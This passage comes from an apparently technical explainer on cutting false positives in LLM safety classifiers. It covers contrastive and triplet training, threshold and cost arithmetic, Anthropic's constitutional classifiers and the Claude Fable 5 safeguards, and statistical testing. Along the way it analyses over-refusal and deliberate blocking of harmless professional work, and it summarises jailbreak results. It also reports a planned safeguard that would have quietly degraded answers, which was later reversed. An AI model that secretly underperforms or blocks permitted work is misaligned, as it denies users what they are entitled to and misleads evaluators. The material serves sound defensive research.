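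The kind of look-alike prompt may matter too. Lu and colleagues used only XSTest. Chen and colleagues trained on prompts from XSTest, OR-Bench and PHTest and tested on other prompts from the same three sets, which makes generalisation easier. On OKTest and CoCoNot, which supplied no training data, the contrastive term helped clearly on Gemma and slightly on Llama 2 7B. Results on Llama 2 13B were mixed, with one score rising by 0.8 points and the other falling by 2.

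Chen and colleagues also ran DCR on four models, including Qwen3 8B. It scored below ordinary fine-tuning in 12 of 20 comparisons on look-alikes and in all 8 comparisons on safety. This isn't a fair replication, because DCR is meant to come before refusal training and these chat models had already learned to refuse. They already refused many look-alikes, and separating the look-alikes' representations wouldn't necessarily undo that. Chen and colleagues also kept DCR's original settings, while choosing GOAL's layers and learning rates separately for different models.

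A developer who has a few hundred good look-alikes should therefore start by adding them to ordinary fine-tuning, in a large enough proportion to matter. A contrastive term is worth testing after that, and its score should be compared with that of ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. For a base model that hasn't had refusal training yet, DCR's contrastive stage is quick enough to include easily in the comparison.

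### Triplet loss for robustness

Contrastive training can also be used to stop a model from giving harmful answers, even when someone deliberately tries to get around its refusals. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) uses triplet losses for this. The method builds on circuit breakers, an earlier defence that pushes a model's representations of harmful material away from their original state so that the model can no longer produce a useful harmful reply.

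The training compares the model being changed with a frozen copy of the original. One triplet loss pulls each new harmful representation towards the average of the harmful representations in the batch and pushes it away from the frozen copy's version. Another keeps each harmless representation close to the frozen copy's version and far from the harmful average. A further penalty discourages changes in the model's predicted words on harmless material, much like the one Peng and colleagues used in MOSAIC.

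Simko and colleagues use "hard negative" in yet another sense, to mean a harmful representation that closely resembles harmless ones, the internal equivalent of a disguised harmful request. Released chat models already refuse most plainly harmful prompts, so those prompts reveal little about the internal states that lead to a harmful answer. The researchers therefore search for such states during training and use them for 30% of the harmful examples. These hard negatives are meant to reduce missed harm and do not directly reduce false positives.

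On Llama 3 8B, the method made the model more robust. In the most demanding test, which covered 41 kinds of harmful behaviour, attacks succeeded on 37 against the original model, 12 against circuit breakers, 5 against the triplet defence without hard negatives and 2 against the triplet defence with them. Those counts come from a judge that checks for useful harmful content. A second judge, which tends to count a reply as harmful even if only its beginning is, counted 27 successes without hard negatives and 31 with them. In a separate test with 80 behaviours, attacks succeeded on none without hard negatives and on 2 or 3 with them, depending on the judge. The evidence that hard negatives help is therefore mixed, even for their intended purpose.

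The part of the loss that keeps harmless representations away from harmful ones didn't clearly improve robustness either. Attacks succeeded on 3 of the 41 behaviours without it and 5 with it, although the full loss did better in the other tests. This part most resembles DCR, but Simko and colleagues use it with ordinary harmless conversations from UltraChat, a large set of general dialogues, rather than with look-alikes.

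The triplet defence largely preserved the model's ordinary abilities. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.4% to 74.3% with the defence, and to 74.9% with hard negatives added. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by less than half a point. RepBend, another defence that alters representations, cut the GSM8K score to 49.1%. These results support Simko and colleagues' claim that their defence preserves standard performance, but school mathematics and general knowledge questions rarely resemble harmful requests.

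Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are more of a concern. The loss preserves how the model represents harmless conversations like those in UltraChat and changes how it represents anything harmful. A question about malware analysis probably has more in common with the harmful examples, so the change could spread to it, as refusal does. Simko and colleagues acknowledge that their models may produce incoherent text when they mistake a harmless request for a harmful one. That is worse for the user than a refusal, which at least makes it clear what went wrong. It is also easier for a developer to miss, because a test that searches replies for phrases like "I'm sorry" would count the incoherent text as an answer.

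## Setting the threshold and counting the cost of errors

Even a well-trained guard model or probe needs a threshold, and the choice of threshold determines how many harmless requests the system blocks for each harmful one it stops. The choice can also make a training method look better than it is.

### Moving along the curve or moving the curve

Each threshold gives a classifier one precision value and one recall value, and the pairs for all thresholds form its precision-recall curve. Changing the threshold only moves the classifier along this curve, whereas a better classifier has a different curve, with higher precision at the same recall.

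Retraining on extra harmless examples can have the same effect as raising the threshold. Suppose a guard has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and retraining changes these to 81% and 2%. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, raising the old guard's threshold until its false-positive rate was 2% would also have given a recall of 81%, so the retraining brought no benefit. If the new guard had kept a recall of 88% at that false-positive rate, it would have been better than the old one.

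Comparing the two guards at equal recall or an equal false-positive rate would show the difference between them. The false-positive rate should be close to the one the system will run at, because two ROC curves can cross. The guard with higher recall at a false-positive rate of 5% may have lower recall at 0.1%. AUC can hide this because it averages recall over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, while a deployed system uses only a small part of that range.

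### Rare harm and precision

Suppose a system receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier with 95% recall catches 950 of them. The table shows how its precision depends on its false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 39,960 | 2.3% |
| 0.4% | 3,996 | 19% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 66% |

On a test set that was half harmful, the classifier in the first row would have a precision of 96%. In use, it raises 42 false alarms for every harmful request it catches. The ratio of correct flags to false ones is

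(recall / false-positive rate) × (harmful requests / harmless requests)

and the second factor is 1 on the balanced test set but 1/999 in this traffic. Better recall can't make up the difference. Even if the classifier caught all 1,000 harmful requests, its precision at a false-positive rate of 4% would rise only from 2.3% to 2.4%.

The false-positive rate itself is an average over different kinds of traffic. Suppose 2% of harmless requests are look-alikes, which the classifier flags 30% of the time, and it flags 0.1% of the rest. The overall rate is

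0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.1% = 0.70%

Look-alikes account for 0.60 percentage points of the overall false-alarm rate. Cutting their rate to 10% lowers the overall rate to 0.30%, whereas halving the rate on ordinary requests lowers it only to 0.65%. Better training on hard negatives can therefore reduce false alarms substantially, provided that it doesn't cause more of them on ordinary requests. If the same training raised the rate on ordinary requests to 0.5%, the overall rate would be back at 0.69%.

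The rate for any one user can also differ greatly from the average. After the improvement, a security analyst would still have about 5% of requests flagged if half of them were look-alikes.

### A threshold from the cost of each error

If *p* is the probability that a request is harmful, blocking it costs less on average than answering it when

*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

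so the threshold for *p* should be

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful.

The threshold must apply to the probability of harm in real traffic, which a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests will overstate. When one request in a thousand is harmful, a developer can correct the classifier's odds by dividing them by 999. A score of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, which become 19 to 999, or a 1.9% chance of harm. A threshold of a 1% chance of harm corresponds to a score of 91%. If a miss were 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would correspond to a score of about 9%, and the system would block many requests that are almost certainly harmless. That may be the right decision when the classifier is screening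 for requests for help with a biological weapon.

Nobody knows the cost of a miss to within a factor of ten, so developers often limit false alarms instead. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for two classifiers that guard its Claude models, one for the user's input and one the model's output. The researchers tried combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts within three limits. The false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and by at most 5 points on the look-alikes in OR-Bench, and it had to stay at or below 5% on single questions from WildChat.

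A limit like this still implies how many false alarms a miss is worth. If lowering the threshold a little further would catch one more harmful request for every 500 extra false alarms, and the developer declines, then the developer considers one miss less bad than 500 false alarms. This number is worth working out, because a limit that sounds reasonable can imply a trade-off that nobody would defend.

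The harm an error does also depends on the policy, so each policy needs its own threshold. But a system usually blocks a request if its score exceeds any of these thresholds, so the false alarms add up. Four policies that each flag a different 0.1% of harmless requests will together block 0.4%. To divide a fixed allowance of false alarms among policies, a developer should estimate how many more harmful requests each policy would catch if it were allowed another hundred. If that would catch 5 more weapons requests or 20 more fraud requests, and missing a weapons request is ten times as bad as missing a fraud request, the developer should lower the weapons threshold.

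### A cheap first stage and a stronger second one

If the cheap first stage of a two-stage system sends a share *e* of traffic on to the stronger second stage, then

recall = first stage's recall × second stage's recall on what it receives

compute per request = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of running each stage once. The second stage can clear a harmless request that the first one flagged, but it never sees the harmful requests that the first one missed. The first threshold therefore has to be low. If the first stage catches 98% of harmful requests and the second catches 95% of those, overall recall is 93%.

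Cunningham and colleagues built two such systems at Anthropic. In the earlier one, the first stage was a language model about a third the size of the second, and it sent on about 10% of traffic. The system therefore used roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything, and most of that went to the first stage. The later system uses a probe as its first stage. The probe takes almost no compute and sends on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to around 0.055, or about an eighth as much. For the requests it sends on, the system combines the probe's score with the second classifier's in proportions of 55 to 45. The researchers found that the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the average beats either one alone.

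### Anthropic's classifiers on real traffic

The first version of these classifiers was far too strict. Sharma and colleagues report that it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Outside testers attacked it for an estimated 3,000 or more hours, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. But this is weak evidence that it separated harmful requests from harmless ones well, since a system that refuses everything would withstand attack even better.

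An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. It also cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The fall from 44% to 0.38 points overstates the improvement, because the improved version covered only chemical weapons, while the prototype also covered biological, nuclear and radiological ones. When Sharma and colleagues applied the new method to the prototype's broader rules, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%, still far below 44%. The new version also let through fewer of the attacks that testers had used on the prototype. Those attacks weren't designed to beat the new version, but changing only the threshold would have let more of them through. Besides resetting the thresholds, the researchers had greatly expanded the written list of harmless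 topics from which they generated training data.

Cunningham and colleagues then compared four systems, including their rebuilt version of the 2025 design. The exchange classifier reads the model's reply with the user's request, which helps it detect replies in code. The jailbreaks in the table are attacks that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative compute | Jailbreaks found | Refusals on real traffic |
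|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two language models in stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper compares the last system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The rebuilt version of the 2025 design is a closer comparison, and its rate was 0.073%, so refusals fell by about a third rather than by seven-eighths. The last system also refuses more than the two before it. Its lower jailbreak rate doesn't justify the extra refusals. It had one jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, but the previous system's rate would produce 1.7 on average over the same number, so the difference is no evidence of greater safety. The reduction in compute is beyond doubt.

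These figures count all refusals, including correct ones, so the share of traffic refused by mistake is even lower. They also come from rules about weapons of mass destruction, a subject that few users raise.

### Training the probe on its highest scores

The probe scores the exchange at every token while the model writes its reply, and the system can stop the reply at any point. But the training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may open with several harmless sentences, and an ordinary loss would penalise the probe for giving them low scores.

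Cunningham and colleagues first average the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word can't trigger a flag. They then weight each position *t* in the exchange by its averaged score *z*ₜ:

weight = exp(*z*ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(*z*/τ)

loss = Σ weight × cross-entropy at that position

The sums run over all positions, and the temperature τ is 1. SupCon applies the same exponential weighting to hard negatives, but here the weighting emphasizes the most alarming passages within one exchange.

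In an exchange with three positions that score −4, −4 and 2, the last position gets 99.5% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is 0.15, so the probe has little left to learn. A plain average of the losses would be 2.72, nearly all of it from the low scores on the harmless opening. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 2.12 and the plain average is 0.72. The weighted loss penalizes a single false peak about three times as heavily, which makes sense when one peak is enough to stop a reply.

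The researchers tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, with every classifier's threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The weighting and the averaging each reduced the share of successful attacks, and combining them reduced it most. Because the refusal rate was the same throughout, these reductions are evidence of a better boundary. But equal refusal rates on WildChat don't guarantee equal rates on look-alikes, and the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

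### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that covered a much wider range of requests. Fable shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, whose hacking abilities the company considered too dangerous for general release. When the classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user got a notice. Anthropic said in its launch post that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

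A share of sessions isn't comparable with the earlier shares of requests. If every session had 20 requests and flags fell on them independently, flagging 5% of sessions would mean flagging about 0.26% of requests. The average also doesn't show who was affected. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes asking Fable "What is protein?" early in launch week and getting the older model. By the time the article appeared, Fable answered the question normally.

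That flag may have been intended. Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had deliberately launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked. A classifier that flags a question about protein under such a policy is working correctly, and any mistake is in the policy.

Anthropic started so broadly because it judged that Fable could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that skilled attackers know how to pass off dangerous work as ordinary research. Even an expert may find the two hard to tell apart, since making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. It also said that a more precise classifier would have taken weeks or months longer, and nobody could have used Fable in the meantime.

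A low threshold can also catch jailbreaks that a higher one would miss. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose a "safety margin". Suppose a harmful request scores 6 and a jailbreak lowers its score to 3. A threshold of 2 still catches it, but a threshold of 4 doesn't. This is probably the best argument for Anthropic's caution, but someone choosing a threshold from scores on undisguised requests won't see the benefit.

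A false alarm also does less harm when the prompt falls back to another model than when it is refused. By the cost formula, if a false alarm is a tenth as harmful, the threshold for a dangerous subject should be about ten times lower. This argument is persuasive for someone with a question about protein, which Opus can answer perfectly well, but less so for people who need Fable in particular. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

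The fiercest criticism was of a safeguard Anthropic had planned, which would have quietly lowered the quality of Fable's answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing advanced language models. According to Understanding AI, the researcher Nathan Lambert called this "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics objected that academics could no longer trust their measurements of the model, and that users couldn't know when they were getting a worse answer.

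They were right, because a user who sees a notice can rephrase the question, switch models or complain, and complaints help the developer find false positives. A hidden false positive does more damage and doesn't show up in complaints. Anthropic reversed the decision within days and made these fallbacks visible. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

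### What has changed since the launch

The first big update made false alarms more common. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable and Mythos after Amazon researchers got Fable to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models and brought Fable back on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. It did not say how many more. It also said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, which suggests that the new classifier added little protection against attackers, though it may have reassured the government.

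In a follow-up post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorted requests into four bands. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as penetration testing, which defenders do every day. They allow many "low-risk dual use" requests but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin. They are meant to allow harmless work, such as log analysis or questions about historical vulnerabilities. These bands help distinguish false positives from blocks that the policy intends. If the classifiers block someone who is reading logs, that is a false positive, and better training data might prevent it. Blocking a penetration tester follows the policy, so only a policy change or proof of who is asking can help.

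Later updates made the classifiers intervene less often. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier with advice from experts, described the harmless uses in detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, probably the same improvement, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. Developers had complained about the interventions. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios they were part of the reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

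Fable 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If the August and November reductions in biology compound, and September's was not an additional reduction, about 9% of the original biology fallbacks remain (0.15 × 0.6).

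It's hard to tell how much of this is a better boundary. At least three things could have reduced the blocks:

- The policy became narrower, so requests that Anthropic used to block on purpose are now allowed on purpose.
- The classifier learned to separate harmless requests from dangerous ones more accurately.
- The threshold rose, which shrank the safety margin.

The August update clearly involved the first, and Anthropic claims the second as well. The company says the retrained biology classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, and that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. But it hasn't published recall before and after either update. The margin at launch was so wide that a higher threshold alone might have removed many false alarms while letting through very little harm. A large fall in blocks with no visible loss of safety therefore doesn't prove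 that the classifier improved.

Many professionals still can't use Fable for their work because its classifiers block penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. A flagged message also stays in the conversation and can trigger another block if the user switches back to Fable. Anthropic charges for requests blocked before any reply in biology, model copying and language-model development because, it says, these categories have the lowest false-positive rates. That implies a higher false-positive rate in cybersecurity, where it doesn't charge for such blocks.

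Anthropic offers these users verification instead of raising the threshold for everyone. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing defensive security or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. The cost formula supports this approach. If only one in 100,000 requests from verified users is harmful, a score of 95% means about a 0.02% chance of harm, compared with 1.9% in the earlier example.

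### Keeping replies away from the boundary

Developers can also change which replies the classifier has to judge. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, study systems in which a guard classifier checks the model's replies and replaces unsafe ones with a refusal. Developers often train the model to get fewer replies blocked. Ball and Haupt argue that this teaches it to write replies that only just pass, and that the guard makes most of its mistakes on such replies.

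If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 9, the guard should block replies with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. For a reply at that threshold, the better decision has an expected cost of 0.9. The expected cost falls to 0.09 for a reply with a 1% chance of being harmful, which the guard lets through, and to 0.1 for one with a 90% chance, which it blocks. Ball and Haupt prove more generally that, under mild assumptions about the costs, a system with the best possible threshold does worst at the threshold itself.

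Their method, Boundary Guidance, uses reinforcement learning with the reward

reward = usefulness of the reply + |guard's score − 0.5|

where a separate model rates usefulness and 0.5 is the guard's threshold. They trained four open models on 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreaks, with Llama Guard 2 as the guard. GPT-4.1 then rated what users would see after filtering.

| Model | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after |
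|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.13 | 2.26 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.63 | 2.66 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.77 | 2.71 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Harmfulness fell for every model. Helpfulness rose significantly for two of them and didn't change significantly for the others, so the combined system's trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness improved with the same guard and threshold.

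The usefulness term matters for small models. When Ball and Haupt dropped it and rewarded only distance from the threshold, overall helpfulness stayed about the same for the three larger models but fell from 2.13 to 1.40 for the smallest. The smallest model's helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24. Its harmfulness also dropped almost to zero. It had probably learned to refuse or say nothing of substance, which is an easy way to score far from the threshold.

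More worryingly, the reward gives a reply that the guard scores as certainly harmful as much credit for distance as one it scores as certainly safe. This makes sense while the guard is running, because the guard will block the harmful reply. But nothing blocks that reply if an attacker gets past the guard or a developer uses the model without one, and ratings taken after filtering don't measure this risk.

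The main comparison is also with the original models, so it doesn't test the claim that ordinary training against a guard produces borderline replies. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and replies were limited to 96 tokens. A developer who wants fewer false alarms on look-alikes would need to repeat the experiment with look-alikes among the prompts, since a good answer to a question about malware may have to use words that bring it close to the guard's threshold.

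## Testing whether the boundary has improved

After adding matched pairs, mined examples or a contrastive loss, a developer needs a test that the new classifier would fail if it had only become stricter or more lenient. The test should mainly compare the old and new classifiers' recall at the same false-positive rate, but the result also depends on which prompts are used and how many.

### Keep each concept on one side of the split

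A request, its matched partner, its rewordings and its translations should all go into the same set, either training or test, as they do in HaloGuard's data. Assigning prompts one at a time almost never keeps them together. If a random fifth of the prompts goes into the test set, about 80% of the test prompts from matched pairs will have their partner in training. A test prompt with four related prompts has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) that at least one of them is in training. Deleting exact duplicates won't help, because the related prompts are different strings.

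Leakage between the training and test sets usually raises the classifier's test score, because a reworded copy of a test prompt has the same label. A matched partner has the opposite label, so having it in the training set can lower the score. A classifier that memorised the harmful version may flag the harmless one.

Astroware's software assigns each whole group to one side of the split using a hash, a fixed function that turns an identifier into a number. *HaloGuard 1.0* explains that the same data and settings therefore always produce the same split. If the hash uses the concept's identifier, a translation added later will also land on the same side as the original. Mishra and colleagues group near-duplicates too, and they took one of their test sets entirely from sources that supplied no training data. This test is harder because, with a split by concept, the test set still shares topics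 and writers' habits with the training data.

Developers also should not use the test prompts to choose between versions of a guard. Suppose 20 versions all have a true false-positive rate of 4%. On 250 harmless prompts, each will make about 10 errors, give or take 3, and the best-scoring version will typically make about 5. A developer who picks that version will report a rate of 2%, although its true rate is still 4%. Developers therefore need a separate development set for choosing data mixes, thresholds and training lengths.

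### Score matched pairs as units

Suppose a test has 100 matched pairs, and a keyword detector flags both members of 80 pairs and neither member of the other 20. Its recall is 80%, but it never classifies both members of a pair correctly. The table compares it with a hypothetical guard that has the same recall.

| | Keyword detector | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Flags only the harmful member | 0 | 60 |
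| Flags both | 80 | 20 |
| Flags neither | 20 | 15 |
| Flags only the harmless member | 0 | 5 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 80% | 25% |

Pairs with both members flagged raise recall and the false-positive rate by the same amount, so they cancel out in the difference:

pairs right − pairs reversed = recall − false-positive rate

For the guard, both differences are 55 points (60 − 5 and 80 − 25). The difference between the flag rates on harmful and harmless prompts is useful even without a record of which prompts belong together, as long as the two groups have the same style. Mishra and colleagues used WildJailbreak prompts, in which the same kinds of jailbreak framing surround harmful and harmless requests, to test the activation monitor proposed in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* at its published threshold. The difference was only 4 to 22 points across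 15 models, compared with 50 for Llama Guard 3 and zero for random guessing.

If the guard flags both members of a pair but scores the harmful one 0.9 and the harmless one 0.7, a higher threshold would separate them, but no threshold can if both score 0.9. It therefore helps to report the share of pairs in which the harmful member scores higher, along with the share that the guard classifies correctly at its actual threshold. A large gap between the two suggests a threshold problem, or scores that run higher on some topics than on others.

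### Report each kind of request separately

A test needs to measure how often the classifier misses disguised harmful requests, as well as its separate false-positive rates on ordinary traffic and look-alikes, because a developer can lower both false-positive rates just by letting more requests through.

Each group may need dividing further. In the tests by Mishra and colleagues, the typical model refused 64.8% of harmful requests with changed surface wording, such as slang or misspellings, but only 4.7% of those wrapped in a persuasive justification. The same model would have a recall of about 35% on a test set with equal numbers of the two, and 59% on one with nine reworded requests for every persuasive one. The ranking of methods also depends on the type of request. Most of the activation monitors caught more of the persuasive requests than the model refused, but most of the monitors using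 activations from the end of the instruction caught fewer of the reworded requests than the model refused.

A combined score such as F1 can hide a poor result on the smaller group. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduces LR-Guard, an 8-billion-parameter guard, and reports an F1 of 97.85 on WildJailbreak. The published precision and error rates imply that the test has about ten harmful prompts for every harmless one, so a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 95. LR-Guard is much better than such a guard, but its false-positive rate of 9.05% is more informative than its F1.

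For an answering model, refusal rates also depend on how the developer identifies refusals. Mishra and colleagues counted them by searching replies for standard phrases. Of 135 replies to harmful requests that the search had counted as answers, an audit found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals that used other phrases. The search also counted helpful answers from OLMoE, a small open model, as refusals because the model often begins them with "As an AI". Developers should therefore read a sample of each model's replies before comparing refusal rates.

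### Put an interval around every rate

If a guard flags 10 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, its measured false-positive rate is 4%, but another 250 prompts of the same kind would give a somewhat different number. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For an error rate *p* on *n* prompts, its ends are

[ *p* + z²/2*n* ± z √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + z²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + z²/*n*)

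with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 10 errors in 250, it runs from 2.2% to 7.2%.

This is wide enough to undo a published comparison. Islam and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 4.0% on XSTest for LR-Guard and 4.8% for Arbiter, the guard that *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* introduced. Arbiter writes out the best case that a prompt is safe and the best case that it is unsafe before deciding between them. LR-Guard learned from Arbiter to make the same comparison without writing it out. Islam and colleagues describe the lower rate as better recognition of harmless prompts. In counts, the result is:

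| | Harmless prompts flagged | 95% interval | Harmful prompts missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR-Guard | 10 of 250 | 2.2% to 7.2% | 9 of 200 | 2.4% to 8.3% |
| Arbiter | 12 of 250 | 2.8% to 8.2% | 6 of 200 | 1.4% to 6.4% |

LR-Guard made two fewer errors than Arbiter on harmless prompts and three more on harmful ones. Even if these differences are real, they could reflect a small move along the same trade-off between the two kinds of error. LR-Guard's solid advantage is speed, as it took about half a second per prompt while Arbiter took nearly ten seconds.

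Overlapping intervals don't always mean that two guards are indistinguishable, because both guards saw the same prompts. A paired test makes use of this by looking only at the prompts on which they disagree. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guards with McNemar's test, which computes

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

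where *b* counts the prompts that only the first guard gets right and *c* those that only the second gets right. A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. For LR-Guard and Arbiter on harmless prompts, *b* − *c* is 2. The result is largest if the guards disagree on just those two prompts, and even then it is 4/2 = 2. On harmful prompts it can't exceed 9/3 = 3. No arrangement of the errors would make either difference significant.

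Reliably detecting a true difference between 4.0% and 4.8% would take about 10,000 harmless prompts per guard if the two guards were tested on separate samples. A paired test would need fewer. Comparing many guards makes chance findings more likely. Ten guards form 45 pairs, so about two comparisons would look significant at the 5% level even if all the guards were equally good. Young therefore required a significance level of 0.05/45, or about 0.1%.

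Ordinary traffic needs the largest samples because its false-alarm rates are so low. A guard with no false alarms on 250 everyday prompts could still have a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, which would be far too high for most services. Lowering the upper end of the confidence interval to 0.1% would take about 3,800 prompts without a false alarm.

All these calculations assume independent prompts, and rewordings of one request aren't independent. Suppose a test has 100 concepts with ten versions of each, and the guard gets all ten versions of a concept either right or wrong. Four failed concepts then produce 40 errors in 1,000 prompts. Treating the prompts as independent gives an interval of 3.0% to 5.4%, but the correct interval is 1.6% to 9.8%, based on 4 failures in 100 concepts. To account for this, the developer can use a bootstrap that repeatedly draws whole concepts at random from the test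 set, with repeats allowed, and record how much the result varies.

A threshold chosen from test data adds its own uncertainty. When Mishra and colleagues matched monitors to a model's false-alarm rate, a typical threshold depended on about 24 flagged prompts out of 536, a rate with an interval of 3.0% to 6.6%. They reset the threshold in each of 1,000 bootstrap samples so that their intervals would also cover this uncertainty.

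A confidence interval computed over test prompts doesn't account for random variation between training runs. Islam and colleagues trained LR-Guard three times with different random seeds. For the version trained on WildGuardMix, F1 had a standard deviation of 0.19 points on the WildGuardMix test and 1.05 on ToxicChat. A one-point gain on ToxicChat from a single training run would therefore be very little evidence of improvement.

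### Test prompts that aren't new

Many apparent improvements are unconvincing once someone checks whether the test prompts were also used in training. Public sets of look-alikes are small and well known, so developers who want fewer false alarms often train on them. DCR and HaloGuard both used XSTest in training, so a good XSTest score from either would be weak evidence that it handles new look-alikes well. HaloGuard's list of training sources includes 20,963 records labelled XSTest, although the original set has only 450 prompts.

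Training and test data can also overlap in less obvious ways. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists 49,550 WildGuard records among the guard's training sources, and its multilingual benchmark, PolyGuardPrompts, comes largely from translated WildGuardMix prompts. The report still calls the benchmark a true test on unfamiliar data, on the grounds that it shares no source of English prompts with the training data.

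Astroware also tested the guard on PolyGuardPrompts at every major stage of development and changed the training mix based on the results. That is a sensible use for a benchmark, but it makes PolyGuardPrompts a development set, so the final score of 86.1 is probably somewhat higher than the guard would get on equally hard prompts not used in its development.

### False alarms that move elsewhere

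The October 2026 study by Mishra and colleagues reports a large gain that disappears on closer inspection. Of the study's harmless test prompts, 236 were everyday instructions with one or two words made to sound violent or criminal, such as a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination". The other 300 were requests with jailbreak-style framing.

The researchers trained a linear probe on the answering model's activations at the end of the user's instruction, using 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples. They compared it with two separate classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and a small network trained on the same examples but given a general-purpose encoding of the text instead of the model's activations. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. The table shows, in percentage points, how many more harmful prompts each detector caught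 than the model refused. The three rows differ only in which harmless prompts were used to set the threshold.

| Harmless prompts used | Linear probe | Text-based network | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming words | +47.1 | +3.4 | +3.1 |
| Jailbreak-style framing | −7.9 | +0.8 | +6.4 |
| Both | −2.0 | +1.2 | +6.8 |

At that threshold, the probe flagged 59% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, while the model itself refused 4%. Those false positives alone make up about a third of all the harmless prompts in the test. Much of the 47-point gain therefore comes from flagging far more prompts of every kind except the one group used to set the threshold. A developer who tested only on prompts with alarming words would miss this and conclude that the probe was a major improvement.

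The probe's training data explain the pattern. Its harmless examples included many from over-refusal benchmarks, which are full of innocent requests with alarming words. It learned to ignore those words better than the text-based network did on the same data, but it didn't learn to ignore jailbreak framing. In one case, it flagged a question about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science because the question came inside a fictitious system upgrade addressed to a "privileged AI".

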